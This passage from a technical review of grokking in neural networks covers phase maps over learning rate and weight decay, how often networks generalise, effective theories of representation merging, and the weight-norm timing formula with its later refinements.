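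| Phase | Training accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

One sweep varied the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder independently. A fast decoder with slow embeddings led to memorisation, because the decoder fitted the scattered sums before the embeddings had moved into place. With very fast embeddings and a very slow decoder, the network generalised late because the decoder learned so slowly. Comprehension required the embeddings to learn faster than the decoder, but not too much faster. This fits the condition that Baek and colleagues later derived for two points to merge.

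Other sweeps fixed the embeddings' learning rate at 0.001 and varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A fast decoder with weak decay memorised the training data, while one with strong decay was too constrained to fit even that data, a phase called confusion. Grokking appeared in a band between comprehension and memorisation. The same four phases occurred for addition, with either regression or classification targets, and for a small permutation task. Liu and colleagues conclude that grokking is an undesirable result of poorly tuned hyperparameters, and that better tuning can remove it.

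The effective theory does not predict this map, because the formation time it gives does not depend on the decoder's settings. The boundary between comprehension and grokking is also partly a matter of definition, since it is set at a delay of 1,000 steps.

Three further sweeps in the toy model varied batch size, the initial spread of the embeddings, and weight decay on the embeddings. With a slow decoder, small batches led to grokking and large ones to comprehension. Embeddings that started closer together also favoured comprehension, again as Baek and colleagues' condition would suggest. Weight decay on the embeddings made little difference.

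Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) made much larger maps in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. They trained networks on modular addition over an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decays γ, and transformers over a 42 by 45 grid. In both kinds of network, the phases were arranged similarly and the time to generalise scaled as 1/(ηγ) when weight decay was weak. The 2022 formula also scales as 1/η but does not depend on γ.

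Grokking does not always appear between the other phases. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) mapped the phases for the task x^y modulo 1997, using operands below a limit that they raised in stages from 97 to 1,997. As the limit rose, memorisation disappeared and comprehension became more common, but no tested combination of learning rate and weight decay produced grokking.

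### Permutations and a transformer

Liu and colleagues also tested the group S₃, the six ways of rearranging three objects. Its table has 36 entries because the order of the two operands matters. With 3 × 3 matrices as embeddings, the network needed about half the table to reach an RQI above 0.95.

The effective theory does not predict this measured 50% threshold, because its calculation of λ₃ relies on linear relations, and relations between products of matrices are not linear. The threshold also comes from a curve that follows the fastest of 11 seeds at each training share, whereas the curve for addition follows the median, so a typical S₃ network may need more than half the table.

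For S₃, predicted accuracy was only a lower bound on real accuracy. The networks gave correct answers to some unseen products that matched no training product. Liu and colleagues infer that the networks had another way of generalising, but do not identify it. The decoder may have ignored some of the nine entries in each matrix, so that two products could differ under the RQI but still produce the same decoder output.

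The test closest to the original experiments used a transformer on addition modulo 53. Each number had an embedding with 256 coordinates, and the transformer had to learn how to combine two of them. It grokked when the embeddings and the decoder had the same optimiser settings. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, showed no structure in the embeddings while the network was only fitting its training data. By the time the network generalised perfectly, the embeddings formed a circle when projected onto the first two of these directions.

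To test whether the network uses the circle seen in plots of its embeddings, Liu and colleagues replaced the trained embeddings with versions that kept only their first few principal directions. The network still reached 99% accuracy. Across 100 seeds, the effective dimension of the embeddings rose until generalisation and then fell sharply. These results link generalisation to a compact representation, but they don't test the effective loss, which can't produce a circle for modular addition.

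The authors also found some of the final structure in the initial random embeddings when these were projected onto the final principal directions. They took this as a hint that training partly selects existing structure. The evidence is weak because the trained embeddings are the initial ones plus the changes made in training, so some resemblance is expected.

In the transformer, moderate weight decay on the decoder made generalisation much faster. The toy model did not need weight decay, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the transformer's embeddings are much larger, though they did not test this. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, had a similar effect. With a high dropout rate, the transformer generalised in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared. Power and colleagues had found weight decay much more helpful than dropout, but they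 compared how much data a network needed rather than how quickly it generalised.

### How often networks grok

Medians and best runs don't show how many networks never generalise, but several studies from 2026 count these failures. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97 and required 99% test accuracy to count a network as generalising. The multilayer networks in this comparison all used GELU, a smooth activation function applied to each unit's output.

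| Network | Width | η | γ | Runs that generalised | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 4 of 5 | 20,000–210,000 |
| 4 layers | 256 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 4 layers | 512 | 0.03 | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 40,000–54,000 |
| 8 layers, residual | 512 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 3 of 5 | 24,000–48,000 |
| Transformer, 1 layer | 512 | 0.001 | 1 | 5 of 5 | 30,000–76,000 |

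The eight-layer network had residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, and normalisation between layers. The paper cites this network's success and the failure at four layers as evidence that deeper networks need such stabilisation to grok. But depth alone was not the obstacle, because a plain four-layer network generalised with all five seeds when it was wider and had a higher learning rate and weaker decay.

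The paper gives two incompatible explanations of the four-layer failure, that the networks were stuck in a memorising solution and that weight decay stopped them from memorising at all. Its data better support the second, because they include no step at which these networks fitted the training set. On the 2022 map, this is confusion, not memorisation. In a separate sweep, a wider four-layer network generalised with all three seeds at γ = 0.001 but could not fit the training data with any of them at γ = 0.002.

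The ranking of activation functions was equally unstable. At the settings where GELU failed with all five seeds, ReLU generalised with two and tanh with three. At the other settings in the table, GELU and ReLU succeeded with every seed and tanh with only two. Whether networks grok more reliably with one activation function than another therefore depends on the settings.

One example run in this study stayed at about 20% test accuracy before it generalised. The paper describes this as near chance, although guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%. The accuracy was probably higher because the network adds its two embeddings and so can't distinguish a + b from b + a. With 20% of the table in the training set, about 20% of the test pairs also appear there in reverse order.

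Whether a network generalises can also depend on how mirror pairs are split between training and test data. Tian and colleagues trained a transformer on half the table for addition modulo 97, but always kept a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. They found no grokking in ten runs with different seeds and splits, although the same model grokked on a random half. When they separated more of the mirror pairs, grokking gradually returned. The number of training examples therefore can't be the only factor that determines whether a network groks. A random half contains at least one member of about 75% of the mirror pairs, while the symmetric half contains only 50% of them. The effective theory already accounts for this difference, since it counts the two orders as one example.

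The number of distinct sums does not fully explain the failure, because the transformer in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalised from a random 20% of the table, which covers only about 36% of the mirror pairs. Differences in architecture or training settings must also matter, and Tian and colleagues' result may not hold for other transformers.

The broadest sweep of multilayer networks covers 384 combinations of task, width, training share, learning rate and weight decay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, reports that 28 of these runs diverged, 297 generalised and 59 had not done so after 150,000 steps. Most combinations had only one seed. Among the runs that generalised, the time T to 95% test accuracy roughly followed

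T ∝ D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) γ^(−0.64),

where D is the share of the table used for training, with a weaker dependence on width. Doubling the training data thus made generalisation about four times as fast. The direction agrees with the effective theory, though the dependence on η is weaker than the predicted 1/η. The comparison is loose, because these networks learned modular tasks and did not add their embeddings.

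The power law also can't hold close to the critical training size. It implies that reducing the training share from 30% to 29% adds about 7% to the time, but Power and colleagues measured an increase of 40 to 50% for each percentage point on their permutation task. The effective theory is at least qualitatively right here, since its predicted time becomes infinite when λ₃ reaches zero.

Near such a boundary, the outcome of a single run can depend on rounding. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with about 12,000 weights on addition modulo 10, starting from a version already trained on text. A run counted as a success if its best test accuracy reached 70%. Test accuracy lagged only briefly behind training accuracy, so the experiment bears more on whether a network generalises than on long delays. Ootani repeated 300 runs with a different number of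 processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers and hence the rounding. There were 74 successes with one thread count and 81 with the other, but 49 seeds changed outcome. Moving 100 runs from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 seeds, although the total numbers of successes were 86 and 85.

The success rate was therefore reproducible even though many individual outcomes were not. With five seeds per setting, a difference between three and four successes, as between eight and two layers in the table, is no evidence of a real effect. Ootani reports three apparent discoveries from single runs that disappeared with more seeds. One was that running on a graphics processor suppresses grokking.

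Selecting runs can make grokking look more regular than it is. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) kept only runs with a long plateau, a sharp rise and a final test accuracy of at least 95%. In one of its three tasks, 24 of 508 runs qualified. The excluded runs may still have generalised, since a gradual rise was also grounds for exclusion. Another task showed clear grokking so consistently that the study used 16 seeds without screening. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a transformer grokked with only one of three seeds on sparse parity, the task of deciding whether a few chosen bits contain an odd number of ones. Modular addition seems to be among the more dependable tasks. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) found it much less sensitive to the seed than a task based on the Ising model, a simple physical model of magnetism.

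Network size also matters when weight decay is weak. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained transformers with 12,000, one million and 50 million weights from scratch on addition modulo 10, with 12 seeds for each setting. Every run generalised at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. At γ = 0.01, the number of runs that generalised fell from 10 to 8 to 1 as the networks grew. The earlier study had also found that strong decay prevents generalisation, with the success rate falling from 90% at γ = 0.1 to zero at γ = 1. Ootani did not see this fall in the new runs and attributes it to the earlier training setup, but the new runs stopped at γ = 0.3 and did not test γ = 1.

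The same study left whole rows out of the addition table and calculated the best accuracy on the held-out entries that the remaining data allow. The limit was 71% with one row missing and 14% with three. None of the 144 runs exceeded its limit by more than chance would explain, even among the largest networks. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' assumption that a network learns only the relations its data imply. However, such a limit applies to any learning method, so the result does not favour their theory over others.

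Ootani treats a run that has not generalised as unfinished rather than a permanent failure, because each run was limited to 15,000 epochs. The same caution applies to all these counts. One of the two-layer networks in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* generalised at step 212,000, so it would have counted as never grokking under Kataria's limit of 150,000 steps.

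## Effective theories for data without a known rule

Liu and colleagues could calculate how the addition network would behave because they knew every equal-sum relation before training began. No comparable set of relations is known for photographs or sentences, so an effective theory for them needs another reason for two representations to move together. The main candidates so far are a shared label and the smoothness of the network.

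### Images that attract by label

An appendix to *Towards Understanding Grokking* replaces equal sums with equal labels. Let f(x) be the vector by which a network represents an image x, and let P be the set of all pairs of images with the same label. The effective loss is

ℓ_eff = ℓ / Z,  ℓ = Σ |f(x) − f(y)|²,  Z = Σ |f(x)|²,

where the first sum runs over P and the second over all images. Images with the same label attract each other. As in the addition theory, dividing by Z makes the loss independent of scale and keeps Z, which Liu and colleagues call the variance of the representations, constant, so the vectors cannot all shrink to the origin.

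In a class of n images with mean μ, the attraction on each image is proportional to n(f(x) − μ), so it points at the class mean. Dividing by Z adds only a common stretching of all the vectors. Apart from this stretching, each image approaches its class mean at the rate 2n/Z, and the class means do not move.

Liu and colleagues tried the loss on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a network with random weights to give each image a starting point in the plane, then moved the points directly for 100 steps without changing the network's weights. Images of the same digit gathered at their class mean, and the means of different digits stayed apart. The loss cannot separate classes and roughly preserves whatever separation the random network produced, so the distance between the class means is little evidence about the loss.

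They also propose training with the loss, which they say provably avoids collapse. Their proof assumes that the points move freely, but the outputs of a network with shared weights don't. A network that has collapsed, representing every image by the same nonzero vector, has an effective loss of zero.

The demonstration resembles neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of image classifiers. In neural collapse, the representations just before the readout gather at their class means, and the class means spread out until every pair forms the same angle. The effective loss produces the gathering but not the equal angles. Liu and colleagues conjecture that a slight repulsion between classes would produce the equal angles, much as electrons on a sphere repel each other into a regular arrangement.

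This loss doesn't determine the three things one would most like to know about grokking, one of which is test accuracy. In the addition task, the numbers in the unseen pair 5 + 9 also occur in training pairs, so training moves their embeddings. But an unseen photograph belongs to no training pair, and its representation depends on the encoder, which the loss leaves out.

There is no critical data size either. In the addition theory, λ₃ falls to zero when the training set has too few relations, whereas here even two images of a digit can merge. The amount of data doesn't affect the speed, because doubling the size of every class doubles both n and Z. There is also no delay, because without a decoder there is no time at which the network has fitted its data. The number of steps in the demonstration, 100, depends on how far apart the random network placed the points.

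The appendix opens by claiming that the effective theory can generalise beyond algorithmic datasets. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues state that the analysis applies only to algorithmic datasets and not to those whose best representation is unknown. The statement in *Omnigrok* is more accurate. The form of the loss carries over to images, but the critical size and the formation time were derived from knowing that the embeddings had to form a straight line.

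### Two nearby inputs in a smooth network

van Rossem and Saxe don't need to know the best representation. They split a network at one of its hidden layers into an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a decoder, which turns the representation into an output. They assume that the network is large enough for both parts to behave like arbitrary smooth functions. If two inputs x₁ and x₂ have nearby representations, a straight-line approximation around their midpoint describes each part well. That leaves only the slope of the encoder, the slope of the decoder and the average output.

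The theory's main assumption is that gradient descent acts directly on the two slopes, whereas real training changes weights. The effective learning rates are 1/τ_h for the encoder and 1/τ_y for the decoder, and these constants account for everything specific to an architecture. The theory also assumes that the two representations move together or apart without rotating.

Let X be the squared distance between the inputs, Y that between their targets, H that between their representations and O that between the network's outputs. A fourth quantity, q, is O minus the dot product of the output difference and the target difference. The equations are then

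dH/dt = −(X/τ_h) q,

dO/dt = −q (H/τ_y + XO/(τ_h H)),

dq/dt = −(H/2τ_y)(3q − O + Y) − (X/2τ_h)(O + q) q/H.

The sign of q determines whether the representations move together or apart. If the targets are equal, q equals O, which is never negative, so the representations can only approach each other. If the targets differ and the output difference has the right direction but is still too small, q is negative and the representations separate. Movement stops when the output difference matches the target difference.

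The squared distance at the end of training is

H_end = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²),

with A = H₀ − (τ_y/τ_h) X O₀/H₀ and B² = (τ_y/τ_h) XY, where H₀ and O₀ are starting values. With large initial weights A dominates, and the final arrangement mostly reflects the inputs and the random start. With small ones B dominates, and the arrangement depends on the inputs and the targets.

This gives a prediction about classes that does not follow from the image loss. In a classification task with one target vector per class, Y is zero for two images of the same class and has the same value for any two images of different classes. Representations of images in the same class should therefore merge, while the squared distance between representations of images in different classes should be proportional to the distance between the images themselves, so digits that look alike should end up closer together. Under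 neural collapse, all the class means would instead be equally far apart.

van Rossem and Saxe first tested the equations on training sets of just two points. Their standard network had 20 layers of 500 units, and they varied its activation function and its connections. After they fitted the two learning rates, the equations matched the curves for H, O and q in every variant. A stricter test fixed the rates from 50 runs at one choice of input and target distances, and then predicted the final distance for other choices. Those predictions also matched, and they are real forecasts, although only for two-point datasets.

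The approximation fails when the initial weights are very large, because the two representations start too far apart for a straight line to describe the network between them. It fails in early layers for the same reason, and in the 20-layer network the theory was accurate only in the second half. It also fails for small networks, which do not meet the theory's assumption that a network can represent arbitrary smooth functions. On exclusive or, a task with four inputs and two possible answers, the 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that share an answer, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one pair.

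MNIST is a harder case because thousands of other images affect any given pair. The paths of one 0 and one 1 still qualitatively resembled the theory's predictions, again with two fitted constants. van Rossem and Saxe also compared predicted and measured distances among 100 digits, averaged over 50 runs. The correlation was 0.703, but it fell to 0.512 when they left out pairs from the same class. For pairs from different classes, the predictions thus account for about a quarter of the variation in distance. They also had to adjust the predicted distances, because predictions made pair by pair can violate the triangle inequality. They see no clear way to extend the approach to larger datasets.

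With small initial weights, the equations produce a long plateau in the training loss followed by a rapid drop. Unlike in grokking, the network has not yet fitted its training data during the plateau, although the loss curves can look similar. The theory has no test examples, so it does not define a generalisation time.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, also predict the final representations but not when they form. They model the effect of noisy, finite training steps as an extra term in the loss that favours small gradients. For deep linear networks without weight decay, they prove that this term makes the hidden layers of two separately trained networks identical up to rotation and scale. Two six-layer networks trained on transformed MNIST images aligned in this way. The proof fails when weight decay replaces the noise term.

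### Merging states in recurrent networks

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, extended the two-point theory to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update an internal state. Their task was to report after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. This task has an exact rule, but the theory doesn't use it. It asks only whether two sequences lead to the same correct outputs whatever symbols follow.

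If they do, their internal states can merge, provided that

C < N G^(n−m).

Here N is the number of continuations in the training data, G (below 1) is the factor by which each update initially shrinks distances between states, m is the length of the shorter of the two sequences, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. More data, smaller initial weights and longer sequences all favour merging. For example, at G = 0.5, adding one symbol to both sequences doubles the right-hand side.

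The experiments agreed with this pattern. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, the two states had the same correct outputs for every continuation. Accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols jumped from chance to 100% across a boundary as the training set grew or the initial weights shrank. The theory predicts that this boundary exists and which way it slopes, but C is unknown, so an experiment has to locate it.

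This work comes closer than the 2024 theory to explaining a delay. The network first gave almost every training sequence its own state, which was enough to fit the data. States then merged until only finitely many remained, at which point the network generalised to sequences of all lengths. The basic equations don't produce the first phase, because in them two matching states only approach each other. To make the states separate first, van Rossem and Saxe used a more flexible approximation with nine variables, in which the two states learn at different speeds. It reproduces the order of events but doesn't predict the number of steps for a new task.

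Van Rossem and Saxe found no clear merging of hidden states in a transformer trained on modular subtraction. They did find a similar pattern in its attention matrix, which records how strongly each position draws on the others.

### Counting the bits in a relation

The data estimate that Baek and colleagues made for remainders modulo 3 works for any relation with a known description length b, the number of bits that single it out among relations of its kind. If each example reveals one randomly chosen bit, learning a share s of the bits takes about

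ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − 1/b)

examples, or roughly 2.3b for 90%. Applied to their tables of 900 entries, the formula gives the following.

| Relation between two elements | Bits b | Examples for 90% of the bits | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| In different groups, with two groups | 30 | 68 | 8% |
| Same remainder modulo 3 | 48 | 108 | 12% |
| Same remainder modulo 5 | 70 | 159 | 18% |
| First smaller than second | 108 | 247 | 27% |

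In the experiments, accuracy roughly followed the estimates but rose somewhat later. The difference, called the inductive gap, depends on the network and has to be measured. The gap shrank when Baek and colleagues gave the decoder a form suited to the relation, such as the squared difference between the two embeddings when the relation involved remainders modulo 3.

The method requires knowing the kind of relation in advance. If a relation has no known properties, b = 900, one bit for each entry, and no entry can be inferred from the others. Photographs have no finite table and no agreed value of b.

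For the question of whether two representations merge, Baek and colleagues turn their condition on the starting values into a probability. If the decoder's initial slope and half the initial distance between the points are random with spreads σ_a and σ_r, the points merge with probability

(2/π) arctan[(σ_a/σ_r) √(η_E / 2η_A)],

where η_E and η_A are the learning rates of the embeddings and the decoder. With equal spreads, equal learning rates give 39%, and embeddings that learn ten times faster give 73%.

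The formula is inconsistent with the paper's account of its experiments. It depends on the ratio of the learning rates, so the boundary between generalisation and memorisation should have a slope of +1 on logarithmic axes. The paper's text gives a slope of −1 and says that generalisation requires the product of the two rates to be below about 10⁻⁷. Under a limit on the product, raising the embedding learning rate would hinder generalisation, whereas the formula predicts that it would help. The same experiments did support the formula in another respect, because the boundary hardly moved when the decoder's weight decay changed. The condition separates merging from memorisation but does not separate prompt generalisation from grokking. Baek and colleagues tested it only on relations of this kind, not on natural data.

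### How long classes take to contract

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, add two things missing from the image loss, a link to test accuracy and a time scale. Let V_c be the average squared distance between the representations of class c and their mean, taken over all possible images of the class and not just the training set. Let m_ck be the distance from that mean to the readout's boundary with class k, or zero if the mean is on the wrong side. Then

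test error ≤ Σ_c p_c Σ_{k≠c} 1 / (1 + m_ck²/V_c),

where p_c is the share of examples in class c. Tighter classes give a lower bound on the error if the means stay in place. The bound is loose, however. With ten similar classes, it guarantees 88% accuracy only when every m_ck² is at least 74 times V_c. A second theorem limits the gap between V_c and its value on the training images, and this limit shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of images per class.

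They show that a network trained with learning rate η and weight decay γ fits its data within a time of order 1/η, and that its training classes contract within a time of order 1/(ηγ). Weak weight decay therefore allows a long delay between fitting and contraction, but this doesn't prove that one occurs, because both times are upper bounds and the classes could contract sooner.

They tested this on MNIST with a four-layer network whose starting weights were eight times the usual size. The spread within classes fell as test accuracy rose, well after the network had fitted the training set, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. In an example run, test accuracy was 88% at step 100,000. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.01, 1/(ηγ) is also 100,000, but the theorem does not specify the constant in front of it, so the two agree only in order of magnitude. The theorem also assumes a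 smooth activation function and a particular kind of starting point, while the experiment used ReLU, which is not smooth at zero, and enlarged starting weights.

Contraction may not be what makes a network generalise. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) encouraged neural collapse in some networks and prevented it in others, and both groups generalised equally well. Relative flatness, a measure of how little the loss changes when the weights change slightly, consistently predicted generalisation. This doesn't contradict the error bound, since tight classes can be sufficient for generalisation without being necessary. But it does mean that the time at which classes contract is not always the time at which the network generalises.

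### Has anyone predicted a grokking time on natural data?

Nobody appears to have predicted in advance the step at which a particular network will generalise. Sakamoto and Sato come closest, but their theory predicts only how the time to generalise changes with η and γ. Forecasting the step would require fitting the missing constant on one set of runs and then using it to predict others.

For arithmetic tasks, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* fits two constants on one setting and predicts the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, about as much as repeated runs of the same setting vary. The formula also needs the weight norm at the moment the network has fitted its training data, so the prediction can only be made partway through the run. Pracher and colleagues derive their 1/(ηγ) scaling from changes in the network's features, but they too tested it only on modular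 addition. For linear models and very simple classifiers, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that researchers can calculate the grokking time from the sample size, the regularisation and the geometry of the problem.

Another approach is to watch a run for an early sign of generalisation. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) examined one such sign, a form of synchronisation inside the network, in 179 runs that grokked across nine tasks. Synchronisation barely predicted when a run would grok. In eight of the nine tasks, the gap between synchronisation and grokking varied more from seed to seed than the grokking time did. The paper points out that anything that changes while a network fits its training data will come before grokking, so an early sign is weak evidence on its own.

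Amir (2026) proves in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* that one cannot in general infer from the training dynamics alone whether or when a network will generalise. The same network can generalise to one distribution of test examples and fail on another. A forecast for photographs therefore needs an assumption about how the test images relate to the training images. Sakamoto and Sato assume that both come from the same distribution.

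## The weight-norm explanation and its timing formula

*Omnigrok* gives a formula for the delay that does not require knowing the best representation. Liu and colleagues track only the weight norm w. In their account, a network that groks starts with too large a norm, fits its training data while the norm is still large, and generalises only after weight decay has reduced it.

### Reduced losses and their shapes

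A weight vector θ has a length, w, and a direction. For each length, Liu and colleagues look for the direction with the lowest training loss:

θ*(w) = the θ with |θ| = w that minimises L_train(θ).

The reduced training loss is L_train(θ*(w)), and the reduced test loss is L_test(θ*(w)). Both are computed by rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every training step and treating the point where training settles as the minimum. The reduced test loss is therefore the test loss at whichever weights training finds, rather than the best test loss possible at that norm.

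The reduced training loss is L-shaped when plotted against the weight norm w. A network with very small weights can't produce outputs large or varied enough to match the targets, so its loss is high. Above a certain norm, it can fit the data exactly. It can also do so at every larger norm, because increasing weights that don't affect the output raises the norm without changing the fit.

The reduced test loss is U-shaped. At small norms it is high for the same reason as the training loss. At large norms many directions fit the training data, but most of them perform poorly on other data. The test loss is lowest at an intermediate norm w_c, in a range that earlier work had named the "Goldilocks zone". Liu and colleagues regard the U as common in practice but not provably universal. Its right arm is less well defined because, where many directions have zero training loss, the one that training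 finds depends on the optimiser, the starting point and the length of training.

### Deriving the delay

Suppose that training starts at a norm w₀ well above w_c. The gradient of the loss quickly moves the weights to a nearby solution that fits the data, and there the gradient almost vanishes. Only weight decay still acts, and each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηγ. After t steps the norm is

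w(t) = w₀(1 − ηγ)^t ≈ w₀e^(−ηγt).

Setting this equal to w_c gives the delay in steps:

t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ).

Halving the weight decay γ doubles the delay, while doubling the starting norm adds only ln 2/(ηγ) steps. The time needed to fit the training data hardly depends on γ, so weak decay produces a long gap between fitting and generalising. A network that starts below w_c should show no gap, because the loss pushes the norm up to where the network does both. Liu and colleagues suggest that grokking is rare in practice because standard starting weights usually give a norm no larger than w_c.

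Without weight decay (γ = 0), the formula gives an infinite delay, yet the million-step division run of Power and colleagues generalised without it. Liu and colleagues say that implicit regularisation can also shrink the norm, but the formula doesn't include it.

### The teacher-student experiment

Liu and colleagues first tested the idea on a task with no symbols to embed. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", a random network of the same shape. Both networks had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 tanh units and five outputs. They used 100 training examples and 100 test examples, and counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01.

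The reduced test loss was lowest at about α = 1, the standard initialisation scale, which is also the teacher's. A student that starts at α = 2 therefore has w₀/w_c ≈ 2. The learning rate was 0.0003, so the formula gives

- for γ = 0.03, 0.693 / (0.0003 × 0.03) ≈ 77,000 steps
- for γ = 1, 0.693 / 0.0003 ≈ 2,300 steps.

The runs lasted 100,000 steps. At α = 2, the student with γ = 0.03 fitted its data early and generalised late, the one with γ = 1 generalised much sooner, and the one without decay never generalised. The formula predicts this order, and its estimate of 77,000 steps falls within the run. In a finer sweep between γ = 0.03 and γ = 1, the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ, while the time to 95% training accuracy didn't depend on it. Students that started at α = 0.5 generalised quickly with any amount of decay.

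The step counts are rough. If the student passes 95% test accuracy while its norm is still 1.2 times w_c, the first prediction drops from 77,000 to 57,000. The calculation also assumes decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights directly. Liu and colleagues report using Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. If the decay had been added to the gradient, Adam would have rescaled it, and once the training loss was negligible each weight would have moved by about η per step regardless of γ. The observed dependence on γ suggests that the decay was decoupled.

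### Norm and representation in the addition task

Networks grok on arithmetic from ordinary starting weights, so a large initialisation can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues add that the suitable norm, w_c, depends on the representation and is larger for a bad one than for a good one. In ordinary addition with random embeddings, the decoder has to learn a separate answer for each of the p(p + 1)/2 addition problems, or 4,753 when p = 97. If the embeddings form an evenly spaced line, it only has to distinguish 2p − 1 points, or 193. Learning more cases requires larger weights, so a norm that suits random embeddings is too large once the line has formed.

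To map this, they describe the embeddings by a single number m, the "messiness":

E = m E_random + (1 − m) E_linear.

The embeddings are random at m = 1 and form a line at m = 0, and w is now the norm of the decoder's weights. For each pair of w and m, training ran for 10,000 steps and changed only the direction of the decoder's weights. At large w, the training loss was close to zero for every m, but the test loss depended strongly on m.

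Liu and colleagues then let w and m follow the slopes of this landscape:

dw/dt = −η_D(∂L/∂w + γw),  dm/dt = −η_R ∂L/∂m.

Here L is the reduced training loss, and η_D and η_R are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. The network first reaches the region of low training loss with its embeddings still messy. Both derivatives of L are nearly zero there, so m barely changes and ln w falls at the constant rate η_Dγ. Eventually the decoder's weights become too small to fit the training data with messy embeddings, and the training loss starts to rise. From then on, the norm can shrink without losing the fit only if the embeddings become less messy. The network moves along the edge of the low-loss region until it reaches m = 0 and generalises.

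If that edge makes an angle θ with the direction of falling norm, the total time is

t = (Λ + h tan θ) / (η_Dγ),

where Λ is the total fall in ln w and h is the fall in m. The first term is the simple delay formula again, and the second is the extra time for tidying the embeddings. More training data makes the angle smaller and the wait shorter. With 45 or 55 training examples the edge led to the generalising solution, but with 25 or 35 it didn't, so the network would never generalise.

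This formula contains γ, unlike the 1/(λ₃η) of the earlier effective theory. In the earlier theory, the embeddings attract each other from the start, whereas here they stop moving once the decoder has fitted the data, until weight decay disturbs the fit. The earlier theory suits a slow decoder and this one a fast decoder. Liu and colleagues call the two-variable path a thought experiment. It assumes that the decoder's direction adjusts much faster than w and m, and that the embeddings move straight from their random positions to the line. The formula for t also assumes equal learning rates.

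They looked for the same pattern in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. Its weight norm rose while it fitted the training data, peaked during the delay before generalisation, and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. In a second run with the same network, task and data, they started the weights at 0.8 times the standard scale and held the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared.

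### What the 1/γ test can show

Liu and colleagues used the same transformer, trained on 30% of the table, to test the predicted dependence on weight decay, γ. The number of steps to generalise was proportional to 1/γ over about two orders of magnitude. Runs from some starting weights were consistently slower than others, but all followed the same relation. On MNIST, with enlarged starting weights, the relation held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1.

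This is good evidence that weight decay sets the length of the delay, but weaker evidence that the delay ends at a particular weight norm, because the theories of Sakamoto and Sato and of Pracher and colleagues predict the same scaling for other reasons. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, prove a more general version. If training minimises the loss plus a small penalty of strength β, and the penalty favours solutions that generalise, the delay is of order 1/(ηβ). The penalty doesn't have to be the weight norm. On addition modulo 97, they also obtained grokking with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and with one that favours low-rank matrices. In both cases, weaker penalties led to longer delays.

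### A proof that slows the formula down

The delay formula assumes that the weights shrink straight towards the origin. They generally can't, because shrinking every weight by the same factor changes the network's outputs and worsens its fit to the training data. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) calls the *Omnigrok* account appealing but informal, and proves a version of it for regression. When the weight decay strength γ becomes very small, training splits into two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a connected set of solutions with minimal training loss. Then, at a time of order 1/γ, they start to drift along this set towards smaller norms.

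During the drift, only the part of the decay that points along the set has any effect. If P projects onto the directions that leave the training loss unchanged, the motion is

dθ/dt = −γPθ,  so  d(w²)/dt = −2γ|Pθ|².

Since |Pθ| is at most w, the norm falls no faster than e^(−γt). In this setting, going from w₀ to w_c therefore takes at least ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ) steps.

This can make a large difference in linear regression with fewer examples than weights, where the data fix one part of the weight vector and only the rest decays. If the fixed part has length 1 and the total norm starts at 2, pure shrinking would bring the norm down to 1.1 in 0.60/(ηγ) steps. It actually takes 1.33/(ηγ) steps, and the norm never falls below 1.

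Boursier and colleagues note that their theorem concerns only optimisation and doesn't by itself imply a better test loss. They use examples to show the link. In one, a model had to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. It fitted the given entries almost at once but got the others wrong. At around 100 units of time the surplus components began to shrink, and by about 10,000 the model had recovered the true matrix. In this example, the solution with the smaller norm is also the simpler one. The proof does not cover classifiers trained with cross-entropy, whose weights can keep growing after they fit the data.

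### The norm-separation delay law

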